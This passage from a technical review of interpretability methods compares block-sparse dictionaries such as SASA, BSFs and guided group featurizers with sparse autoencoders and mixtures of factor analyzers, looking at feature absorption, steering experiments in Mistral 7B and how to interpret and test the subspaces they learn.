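The member test is a fairer comparison because both methods have the same limit on coordinates. For each family, Dalili and Mahdavi chose either the one block of six coordinates or the set of up to six SAE latents that best detected the family. They then trained a linear classifier on those coordinates to identify the member, such as which weekday a token names. In the main setup, SASA reached 86.2% on new examples and BatchTopK, the best SAE, reached 68.9%. With 24 coordinates allowed, the scores were 94.8% and 86.7%.

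But the rules for choosing units put a concept split across several units at a disadvantage. A unit qualifies only if it is active on at least half of the family's examples, so a latent for Tuesday can't qualify if Tuesday makes up a seventh of the weekday examples, even though it would identify Tuesday perfectly. In the sparsest setting, raising the limit from six to 24 coordinates didn't change any SAE's score, presumably because no more latents qualified.

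The test therefore shows that a SASA block that detects weekdays usually also distinguishes between them. An SAE may still have this information in latents that the test leaves out. Blocks of two also provide much of the improvement over SAEs (see the table), so the gain can't come entirely from having a whole family in one large block.

#### What happens at equal reconstruction?

The comparisons so far use the same number of active coordinates for each method, and SASA's reconstructions are worse under that condition. Dalili and Mahdavi's results for 12,288 directions also include a SASA and a TopK SAE with nearly equal CE scores. In that comparison, SASA uses 40 active blocks and the TopK SAE uses 60 active latents, but SASA needs four times as many active coordinates.

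| Measure | TopK SAE, 60 active coordinates | SASA, 240 active coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| CE score | 99.2% | 99.3% |
| First-letter absorption | 11.0% | 14.8% |
| Family absorption | 43.4% | 36.6% |
| Member identified from up to 6 coordinates | 66.1% | 68.0% |
| Member identified from up to 24 coordinates | 67.8% | 87.6% |

Most of SASA's advantage disappears. The difference in family absorption is smaller than the variation between random starts, and the SAE does better on first-letter absorption. Only the last row still shows a large gain, and it's subject to the same selection rule. SASA's better results therefore depend largely on accepting less accurate reconstructions.

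#### Describing blocks in words

SASA also scored lower than the three SAEs on AutoInterp, with 83.2% compared to 86.3 to 88.4%. In this test, a language model reads examples that activate a unit and writes a short description of the unit. The score measures how well the model can use that description to predict which new examples will activate the unit.

Dalili and Mahdavi suggest that it is hard to cover several related values with one description. That is plausible, since "weekday names" is easy to describe, but it is less clear what "dates, seasons and years" includes. The test also uses only the length of a block's contribution and leaves out the information in its coordinates, which is the main reason for having a block.

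### What individual blocks contain

Some SASA blocks have a recognizable subject. One in GPT-2 responds to weekdays, months, seasons and years, with each category in its own region of the block. Another separates sports, championships and awards. In Mistral 7B, a geographical block places cities and countries in different regions.

The calendar block is narrower than the subspaces NDM found in GPT-2 but much broader than a weekday plane. It may have merged rings that never appear together, since a single token can't name both a weekday and a month.

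Dalili and Mahdavi also plotted the months in this block as a circle, but they chose the projection by fitting the months to evenly spaced points in calendar order. With six coordinates and only twelve months, this fit would explain about half the variance even if the months were arranged at random. The plot is therefore weak evidence that GPT-2's block contains a ring.

The evidence is better in Mistral, where the average codes for the months formed a complete ring in calendar order inside one block. Dalili and Mahdavi looked for every unit that responded often to at least one month and rarely to other text, and found eight SASA blocks, compared with 77 latents in the SAE that Engels and colleagues had trained. Two blocks made the largest contributions around the ring and accounted for 67% of the eight blocks' total activity, while the 12 most important latents accounted for 28% of the SAE's.

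SASA gives a researcher far fewer units to examine, but the number of directions falls less, because eight blocks of eight contain 64 directions. The months are also spread across more than one block, which resembles the splitting that Jerpelea and Ananthram found in vision models.

SASA also had less absorption than the published SAE on the first-letter test in Mistral. Mean absorption fell from 66.1% to 25.9%, and full absorption fell from 17.0% to 4.4%. SASA had half as many directions as the SAE, was trained on half as many tokens and explained more of the variance. But it used about 80 active coordinates, while the SAE used 285. In the main GPT-2 setup, BatchTopK's mean absorption rose from 9.1% to 32.4% as the number of active latents rose from 60 to 240, so some of the difference in Mistral may come from sparsity alone.

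#### How much do the blocks overlap?

In a smaller GPT-2 dictionary with ten active blocks, Dalili and Mahdavi measured the overlap between pairs of the 500 most active blocks, using only the directions that accounted for most of each block's output. The median overlap was 0.131, about the same as for randomly oriented subspaces of four to six dimensions. But 0.16% of the pairs, or about 200, overlapped by more than 0.5.

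The recovery condition discussed earlier depends on the largest overlap between blocks, so for this dictionary it guarantees recovery only when a single block is active. SASA may still select the right blocks when more are active. The high-overlap pairs would be a good place to look for concepts that SASA has split.

### Adding and removing months in Mistral

To test whether Mistral uses what the blocks contain, Dalili and Mahdavi used prompts such as "The class meets on Monday. The class meets on". They changed the layer 8 activation at "Monday" and measured the total probability of weekday names as the next token. They did the same for months.

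For each concept, they chose the block whose norm best separated its names from other tokens. They then removed the activation's component in that block's eight-dimensional subspace. As controls, they did the same with the subspace of the next-best block for that concept, the subspace of the block for the other concept, or a random eight-dimensional subspace.

| Subspace removed | Probability of a month name | Probability of a weekday name |
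|---|---|---|
| None | 86.1% | 90.0% |
| Selected block | 40.9% | 45.2% |
| Next-best block for the concept | 85.9% | 88.1% |
| Block for the other concept | 84.7% | 88.9% |
| Random | 86.1% | 90.0% |

Subtracting a random vector of the same length as the removed part also had almost no effect, so the drop depends on which subspace was removed and can't be explained by the size of the change.

For the opposite test, they replaced the name with an unrelated noun, such as "lamp", and added the block's average contribution for months or weekdays. Adding this vector once raised Mistral's probability of a month name from 5.6% to 34.6% and of a weekday name from 5.0% to 52.0%. Doubling the vector raised the probabilities to 78.7% and 80.1%. Vectors of the same length from the other blocks or in random directions raised neither probability above 11.3% at double strength.

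The vectors also worked in sentences written for the other concept. In the weekday sentences, the doubled month vector raised the probability of a month name from 0.6% to 56.8%, but the probability of a weekday name only from 5.0% to 8.7%. The block therefore contains more than a general signal that a date comes next.

These results are good evidence that Mistral uses the selected blocks. They don't show that the concept needs a block, because the addition uses a single fixed vector, which an SAE latent could also supply, and the comparison didn't include an SAE. The score also counts every month as equally good, so it tests whether the block leads Mistral to predict a month as the missing word, but not whether the position inside the block determines which month.

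Removing the block also leaves much of the effect in place. It lowers the probability from 86.1% only a little over halfway to 5.6%, the level when an unrelated noun replaces the month. The rest of the effect could come from other blocks, from directions that SASA reconstructs poorly, or from information that earlier layers have already copied to other tokens.

### Regions instead of sums

SMixAE and mixtures of factor analyzers (MFAs) also target language models. Fel and colleagues compared SMixAE with BSFs only on synthetic data, which does not show how the two would compare on text.

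Shafran and colleagues tested MFAs in much more detail, on two layers each of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Some regions cover a broad theme, such as film genres, while others centre on one word. In the region for "National", one direction leads towards words such as "League" and "Football" and another towards "Commission" and "Congress". Gemma's regions became mostly narrow as their number grew, but Llama's stayed mostly broad even with 32,000 regions.

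Several neighbouring regions often cover one broad concept, such as emotion. A language model judged whether each of 670 regions shared a theme with each of its three nearest neighbours. At least one neighbour matched for 61% of the regions, and all three matched for 20%. MFAs therefore split broad concepts too, but the pieces are close together and easy to group.

#### Are the parts interpretable?

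Shafran and colleagues also compared how much of an activation each method explains in terms a person can understand. An MFA usually splits an activation into two parts, the region's centre and the activation's offset from it, while an SAE gives one part for every active latent. They added up the lengths of the parts that made sense in context and divided by the total length of all parts. This ratio averaged 0.96 for MFAs and 0.29 for SAEs.

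The size of this gap depends on how the parts were judged. For an SAE latent, a language model checked whether an existing description fitted the context. For an MFA offset, people checked whether the activation's nearest neighbours in the region shared something that distant points lacked. The second test can succeed even if nobody has described the direction. Still, an explanation with two parts is much easier to check than one with dozens.

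#### Does an MFA need its subspaces?

A benchmark for finding variables inside language models gives stronger evidence. Each method chooses which part of an activation to patch, and scores well if the model's answer changes as it should. MFAs beat SAEs by 4 to 14 points on tasks where the variable is a city's continent, country or language. On a task where the variable is the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, MFAs scored 80.2 on Gemma and 70.5 on Llama, compared with 64.9 and 65.6 for SAEs. A supervised method scored about 92 on both models.

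The comparison somewhat favored the MFAs, because Shafran and colleagues trained them on the benchmark's own training prompts and took the SAE scores from the benchmark's paper.

When the Gemma tests were repeated using only the regions' centres, the scores for cities hardly changed, so the subspaces added almost nothing there. But on the multiple-choice task, the score fell from 80 to 39. Apparently, the continent determines which region an activation falls in, while the position of an answer is a smaller variation found only inside the regions.

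To steer the models, Shafran and colleagues moved activations part of the way towards a region's centre and scored the generated text for fluency and for how well it matched the concept. The median score was about twice that of SAEs on Gemma and about a third higher on Llama, except in Llama's layer 8. Describing the concept in the prompt worked better than either method. The test used only the centres, so it provides little evidence about subspaces.

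### Does block sparsity suit language?

Fel and colleagues, who developed BSFs for vision models, suspect that applying block sparsity directly to language would be a mistake. They expect blocks to fit language badly, just as single directions fit manifolds badly. They cite Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), who argue in *Priors in Time* that SAEs treat the concepts on successive tokens as independent, although text has a lot of structure over time. For example, many words in a sentence describing Harry Potter share attributes, so the activations at those words are correlated.

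BSFs and SASA both encode each token separately, and their losses don't relate a block's coordinates on one token to its coordinates on the next. If a passage is about Harry Potter for 200 tokens, a block that represents that topic must be selected again as one of the 20 active blocks on every token, and the encoder must recompute its coordinates each time. Grouping directions makes a concept simpler to represent on one token but doesn't use the fact that the previous token had the same concept.

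SASA's results don't rule out this objection. The SAEs in the comparison also encode each token separately, so the tests can't reveal a weakness that all the methods share. The ten families in the absorption tests consist of concepts that a word or short name identifies, such as Tuesday or Canada, so they depend relatively little on structure over time. A harder test would check whether one block tracks something that lasts for many tokens, such as the topic or the person that "she" refers to.

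Fel and colleagues also didn't test the objection directly, because they didn't train a BSF on a language model. A method that ignores time could still find useful blocks, just as SAEs find many useful directions. SASA's results suggest that, at the same number of active coordinates, blocks can keep some families of words together better than single latents can.

Engels's team had a different doubt, that a dictionary of any kind could reconstruct activations perfectly with very few active units and still miss most of their geometry. For example, a language model represents each token with a fixed vector, called its embedding, before the first layer. An SAE with one latent for every token in the vocabulary would reconstruct these vectors perfectly with only one latent active at a time. But the embeddings could contain far more curves and surfaces than there are tokens, because the same word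 can belong to several of them. Larger units wouldn't necessarily fix this. The team thought researchers might need to study how the model uses its activations instead.

Researchers have also looked for manifolds in language models without training blocks. Besides the groups that Bhalla and colleagues found, Goodfire's *Can SAEs capture neural geometry* shows more manifolds, found by clustering SAE latents in Llama-3.1-8B. Goodfire, an interpretability company where many of the BSF researchers work, doesn't consider clustering the most efficient approach and says it is developing new architectures to find manifolds.

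SASA's tests stop at Mistral 7B, a model from 2023, so they don't show how blocks behave in much larger language models. The closest recent evidence comes from *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models*, which studies robot models that read written instructions. Changing a few blocks at the noun in an instruction redirected a real robot to another object. Some blocks also tracked the state of the task and the robot's progress through it, so at least in robot models, blocks can represent something that develops over time even though BSFs encode each token separately.

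## How can a learned subspace be read and explained?

The blocks in a trained dictionary have no labels, so researchers had to work out what each one represents by finding what the inputs that activate it have in common. This is how they learned that one GPT-2 block covers dates and another covers sports. Fel and colleagues use a block's norm to tell whether a concept is present and its coordinates to tell which version of the concept it is.

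### The norm and the coordinates

The norm works much like the value of an SAE latent and can be shown on an image as a heatmap in a single colour. To show the coordinates, Fel and colleagues colour each patch by its position inside the block. For a DINOv3 block that responds to rabbit faces, the heatmap covers the whole face, and the coordinates give the eyes and nose different colours.

The norm can also depend on which version of the concept is present. Suppose training stretches the weekday ring into an ellipse twice as long as it is wide, with Monday at one end. Monday's contribution then has length 2 and Wednesday's has length 1.07, although both words name a weekday equally clearly. A norm of zero is also ambiguous, because a block has zero norm both when its concept is absent and when it narrowly misses the top k.

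Some evidence suggests that models use position in a similar way. Engels and colleagues moved Mistral 7B's weekday activation to a grid of points in the weekday plane, with 100 angles and radii from 0 to 2. The angle encoded the day in the model's answers. Words that fall between two members of a family can also have sensible positions. In Mistral, "weekend" lies between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" lies between December and January.

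### Choosing axes inside a block

Researchers can't interpret a block's learned coordinates directly, because rotating the basis changes the coordinates without changing the block's contribution. Fel and colleagues therefore apply principal component analysis (PCA) to the contributions to choose new axes.

1. Collect the block's contributions on every token or patch where it is active.
2. Find the direction along which they have the largest average squared length.
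3. Find the next such direction among those perpendicular to the first, and continue until there is one axis per dimension.
4. Calculate each contribution's coordinates on these axes, u_g = z_g D_g V_gᵀ, where the rows of V_g are the axes.
5. For images, use the first three coordinates as the amounts of red, green and blue.

Fel and colleagues write steps 2 and 3 as a single maximisation over all the axes. As written, that formula determines only the subspace, because rotating the axes within it leaves the total unchanged. Choosing the axes one at a time gives them an order.

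They describe the result as the concept's factors of variation in decreasing order of salience. But PCA orders axes only by variance, and sometimes the variances don't determine any axes. If contributions are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, the variance is 0.5 in every direction. PCA will still return a first axis, but its direction depends on chance in the sampling, and a second sample would give an unrelated one.

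Real data are rarely so even, but unevenness doesn't make the axes meaningful. Suppose the seven days of the week lie on a perfect ring and Monday appears twice as often as each other day. The average squared length is then 0.5625 along Monday's direction and 0.4375 perpendicular to it, so the first axis points at Monday. If Friday were the common day instead, the axis would point at Friday, even though the ring hadn't changed. The axis only reflects which day people write about most.

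Fitting the axes separately on two halves of the data would expose the first problem but not the second, because both halves would contain the same surplus of Mondays. The two fits might also give the same plane but different axes within it. For example, if each harmonic of the InceptionV1 curve block splits its variance evenly between two axes, the third colour in the block's map shows an arbitrary direction from the second harmonic.

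#### When the largest variance is something else

An axis with a large variance can also have little to do with the differences a researcher wants to see. In Engels and colleagues' GPT-2 clusters, the first component was usually an intensity direction, and the calendar rings appeared in the second and third. In *Negative Results on Group SAEs*, the month ring appeared only in the third and fourth components.

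Part of this can come from the average contribution, which steps 2 and 3 don't subtract. If a ring of radius 1 lies in a plane at distance 1 from the origin, the average squared value is 1 along the direction towards the ring's centre and 0.5 along each direction in its plane. The first axis then points towards the centre and has the same value for every day. Subtracting the average removes this axis, but it doesn't remove an intensity that varies from token to token.

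Other information in the activation can hide a structure. In layer 25 of Mistral, at the token just before the answer to a weekday problem, Engels and colleagues looked for the answer and saw no ring in the leading components. They used regression to remove everything that the starting day and the number of days to add could explain separately, and a clear ring of answers appeared in what remained. A block should already exclude much of this interference, but one that mixes several concepts could hide a ring in the same way.

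Showing only three components as colours also leaves out much of the variation within a block. Chang and Krutsylo (2026), in *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*, plotted four blocks of 12 directions from differently trained dictionaries. The first three components captured between 35% and 51% of the variance, so two patches with the same colour could still differ considerably. Chang and Krutsylo warn that such plots don't establish how many dimensions a concept has.

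Choosing axes by independence instead of variance doesn't work for the blocks that most need axes, those that are single features. ICA run inside a block looks for a rotation that makes the coordinates independent. If such a rotation exists, the block consists of parts that vary independently, and by Engels and colleagues' definition it is not a single feature.

An angle describes a ring better than any pair of straight axes, but someone has to recognise the ring first, which is harder in a block of six or eight dimensions. Dalili and Mahdavi acknowledge that finding a subspace doesn't automatically give meaningful coordinates, and that their own interpretation often depends on manual inspection. Treating the subspace as the unit therefore postpones the choice of basis until someone tries to interpret the block.

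### Testing whether a block holds one concept

Before naming a block's axes, a researcher should check whether the block holds a single concept. Engels and colleagues define an irreducible feature and use two indices to measure irreducibility. One of these, the separability index, tests for independent parts.

1. Project the points onto a plane, subtract their average and rescale them to a standard size.
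2. Rotate the axes through 1,000 angles.
3. At each angle, sort the points into a 40-by-40 grid and estimate the mutual information between the two coordinates.
4. Take the lowest value.

A value near zero means that some rotation splits the plane into independent features. Normally distributed noise always splits this way, so it also gets a low score.

The ε-mixture index tests for parts that don't occur together:

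M = max over v and c of P(|v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²]),

where f is a point in the plane, v is a direction and c is a shift. The formula describes a narrow band around a straight line. With ε = 0.1, the band extends on each side by a tenth of the points' typical distance from the line. Gradient descent looks for the band that contains the largest share of the points. A large share suggests that one part of the feature is often absent while another is active.

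The values below follow from the definitions for three idealised cases. Engels and colleagues rank clusters by the product in the last column.

| Points in the plane | Separability index S | Mixture index M | (1 − M) × S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent coordinates, each spread evenly | 0 bits | 11% | 0 |
| Two concepts on separate axes, equally common and never together | 1 bit | 52% | 0.48 |
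| Seven equally common weekdays on a ring | 1.95 bits | 29% | 1.39 |

The ring gets the highest score, as it should. Its mixture index isn't zero, because a band can always cover two of the seven days.

For GPT-2, Engels and colleagues calculated the indices on the planes formed by consecutive pairs of each cluster's components, from 1 and 2 through 4 and 5, and averaged the results. This takes much less computation than searching every possible split, but it can miss a structure that needs three dimensions at once. The weekday, month and year clusters all scored near the top of the 1,000 clusters. The researchers had already found these three by looking through about 500 clusters by eye, so the ranking supports the indices, but it wasn't how the clusters were discovered. Many other high-scoring clusters have no clear interpretation.

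The same measurements could help check trained blocks. For example, a block might merge two of the line segments in Jerpelea and Ananthram's synthetic data and represent them on perpendicular axes. Each segment is rare, so nearly every input that activates the block would contain only one of the two. A band around either axis would then contain about half of the points, which should make the merger easy to detect.

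Huang and Hahn's measure, the average distance to the nearest neighbour, also works in larger subspaces. In one of their toy models, they compared subspaces that mixed groups of features with the purer ones that NDM found after more training. The average distance was 0.011 in the mixed subspaces and 0.004 in the purer ones when they searched 1,024 activations, but 0.212 and 0.194 when they searched only four. The measure therefore needs a large sample. Researchers can use it to compare two ways of dividing the same activations, but it gives no threshold for purity.

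#### A ring made of separate features

Even a clear ring doesn't show whether there is one concept or several. Peng and colleagues picked 12 month-related latents from an SAE with 131,072 latents and applied PCA to their codes alone, ignoring their directions. The geometry of the months still appeared. A manifold can therefore come entirely from which individual features tend to be active together. Because they chose the latents by inspection, the result doesn't show how common such cases are.

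PCA can arrange the 12 months in a ring even when each month has its own latent and the latents' directions are all perpendicular. Suppose each latent has a value of 1 for its own month, 0.3 for the months on either side and 0 for the rest. The first two principal components of the resulting activations then put the months on a ring in calendar order and account for 40% of the variance. If the latents didn't respond to neighbouring months, all the components would have equal variance and PCA wouldn't favour the ring.

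One could describe these activations as 12 correlated features or as one concept whose manifold spans 11 dimensions once the average is removed. The indices can't distinguish these descriptions because they measure dependence, which both descriptions include. The same doubt made it hard for Engels's team to measure the success of group SAEs, and they had only a few known rings to use as ground truth.

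Engels and colleagues also considered a definition based on what the model does. For a chosen set of prompts, they look for a subspace whose contents determine the answer. Replacing its contents with those from another prompt should make the model give that prompt's answer. The subspace is reducible if the model can process two perpendicular parts of it separately and adding the results gives the same answer.

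This definition is closer to a test of whether the model uses the subspace as a unit. Engels and colleagues didn't make it their main definition because it requires prompts chosen in advance, so it can't be used to find unknown concepts. The result could also depend on the task, so a block might count as one unit for some tasks and several for others. For example, deciding whether a day falls on a weekend might need only one direction in the weekday plane, while counting forward from that day needs two.

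### Describing a block in words

Labelling thousands of blocks by hand is impractical, so researchers use language models to write the descriptions. One short description may not fit several related values, as SASA's lower AutoInterp score suggested. For the GPT-2 block that covers weekdays, months, seasons and years, "words about time" could wrongly include "minute" and "soon", while a full list would omit how its members relate.

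An explanation can get a perfect AutoInterp score and still leave the block's coordinates unexplained. "Names of weekdays" could predict exactly when the weekday block is active without identifying which day it is, which leaves out 2.81 bits of information if the days are equally common. A full description also has to predict the block's contribution. An example is "the block responds to the names of weekdays and places them around a ring in calendar order."

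One way to test this would be to give a language model the description and the positions of a few reference examples, and ask it to predict the positions of new inputs. The score would be the share of the contributions' variance that its predictions explain. Rotating the learned basis wouldn't change the score, because it doesn't change the contributions. On the ideal weekday ring, the description "days of the week" would score 0%. One that distinguishes Monday to Friday from the weekend could score at most 32%, by predicting the average position of each group. One that gives the full calendar order could score 100%.

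Dalili and Mahdavi tested whether a block's coordinates identify the member of a family. This test partly explains what a block represents, but it needs labelled members and doesn't produce a description. Controlled inputs can help produce one. Jerpelea and Ananthram drew images that varied in colour, position, orientation, frequency or shape, and found dedicated blocks for each property. The test of the DINOv3 lighting block also used controlled inputs.

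A description could also predict what happens when someone moves an activation within the subspace. Dalili and Mahdavi moved Mistral's activations around the rings for days and months, which changed its calendar predictions. Moving activations along a curve for age made "senior" more likely relative to "child". They fitted these curves to the raw activations, so the next step would be to write a description of a trained block, repeat the changes using the block's coordinates, and check the description's predictions.

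### Guiding blocks with object labels

Using labels during training can also make blocks easier to name. Chang and Krutsylo's Guided Group Featurizers (GGF) add labels to the Vanilla BSF for DINOv3. The labels cover 75 categories, such as birds, doughnuts and baseball gloves, and come from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which people have outlined the objects.

1. For each category, collect the patches that its objects cover by at least half. Use the 12 strongest directions in their activations to initialise one block, and start any remaining blocks at random.
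2. Train the dictionary for reconstruction alone.
3. For each category, select the block that best reconstructs its objects and the block that best detects them. These can be different blocks.
4. Continue training with an additional loss for each of these two tasks.

The reconstruction task uses the difference δx between the average activation on an object and the average on patches without that category. The same difference in the selected block's contribution is δr. The loss is

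‖δx − δr‖² / ‖δx‖²,

which is 0 if the block reproduces the whole difference and 1 if it contributes none of it. The detection loss rewards a large block norm on the object and a small one elsewhere. After training, the dictionary no longer needs the outlines.

To measure coherence, Chang and Krutsylo formed three pairs from the six images that activated each block most strongly. Without being given the training method, language models judged whether the marked parts of each pair shared a specific meaning, such as an object, a part or a material. In the table, "capture" is the share of the object difference that one block reconstructs. Average precision measures how well the block norm ranks patches on the object above other patches.

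| Measure | Blocks in dictionary | Vanilla BSF | GGF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with a shared specific meaning | 75 | 59.9% | 93.4% |
| Capture | 4,096 | 21.4% | 42.8% |
| Average precision | 4,096 | 51.7% | 74.8% |
| Variance explained | 4,096 | 80.4% | 76.9% |

These gains are large, and reconstruction gets only modestly worse. The capture and detection gains arise partly because GGF trains for almost exactly what these tests measure. Coherence is more independent evidence, but it covers only the strongest responses, so it may miss a second concept that activates the block more weakly.

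Comparisons with partial versions of GGF show where the gains come from. With 4,096 blocks, initialising from the outlines and then training only for reconstruction raised average precision to 68.6%, but capture only to 23.6%. Adding the object losses with fixed weights raised capture to 42.3%. With 75 blocks, a Vanilla BSF trained with the object losses but without the outline initialisation reached a coherence of only 67.9%. The starting directions therefore seem to matter a great deal, which would make sense if training rarely moves a concept from one block to another.

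#### Beyond the labelled categories

Chang and Krutsylo also guided training with about half of the categories and tested the rest. For each withheld category, they used separate labelled images after training to choose one block, and set a threshold that gave about 5% false positives. GGF's blocks detected 66.1% of the images that contained the category, compared with 59.2% for the Vanilla BSF with object losses and 57.2% for the ordinary Vanilla BSF. Some of the benefit therefore extends to objects that had no labels during training. At the patch level, however, GGF's average precision was 22.9%, almost the same as the 22.2% for the Vanilla BSF with object losses.

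They also ran GGF on synthetic data like that of Fel and colleagues. GGF recovered 98.2% of a concept's variance on average, compared with 96.8% for the Vanilla BSF, 93.3% for their Group Lasso version and 86.8% for the Grassmannian BSF. GGF's lead is weak evidence for guidance, since its training used each concept's true contribution. The unguided designs had the same number and size of blocks, so the ten-point gap between the Vanilla and Grassmannian BSFs supports the earlier suspicion that the Grassmannian BSF's tied encoder limits recovery.

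#### What labels give up

The most obvious drawback is that the method needs outlined objects, which are much harder to obtain for concepts such as irony or the topic of a conversation. Labels also direct the dictionary towards categories people have already named. Chang and Krutsylo acknowledge that an object is only a proxy for a concept. A network may organise its activations around properties that many objects share, such as lighting. In a dictionary with thousands of blocks, most blocks can still learn such properties, but in the 75-block version every block starts from an object category.

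Labels also limit what we can infer about the network from a block. A block for baseball gloves that emerges from unguided training is some evidence that gloves form a natural unit in the activations, whereas one that the training loss rewarded for responding to gloves shows only that the activations contain enough information to distinguish gloves from other things.

Guidance also leaves most of the second reading to be done. The detection loss uses only the block norm. The reconstruction loss encourages the block to preserve differences between individual objects, but rotating the basis doesn't change this loss. A GGF block for birds may therefore be easier to name than an unguided one, but a researcher still has to find out what its 12 coordinates mean.
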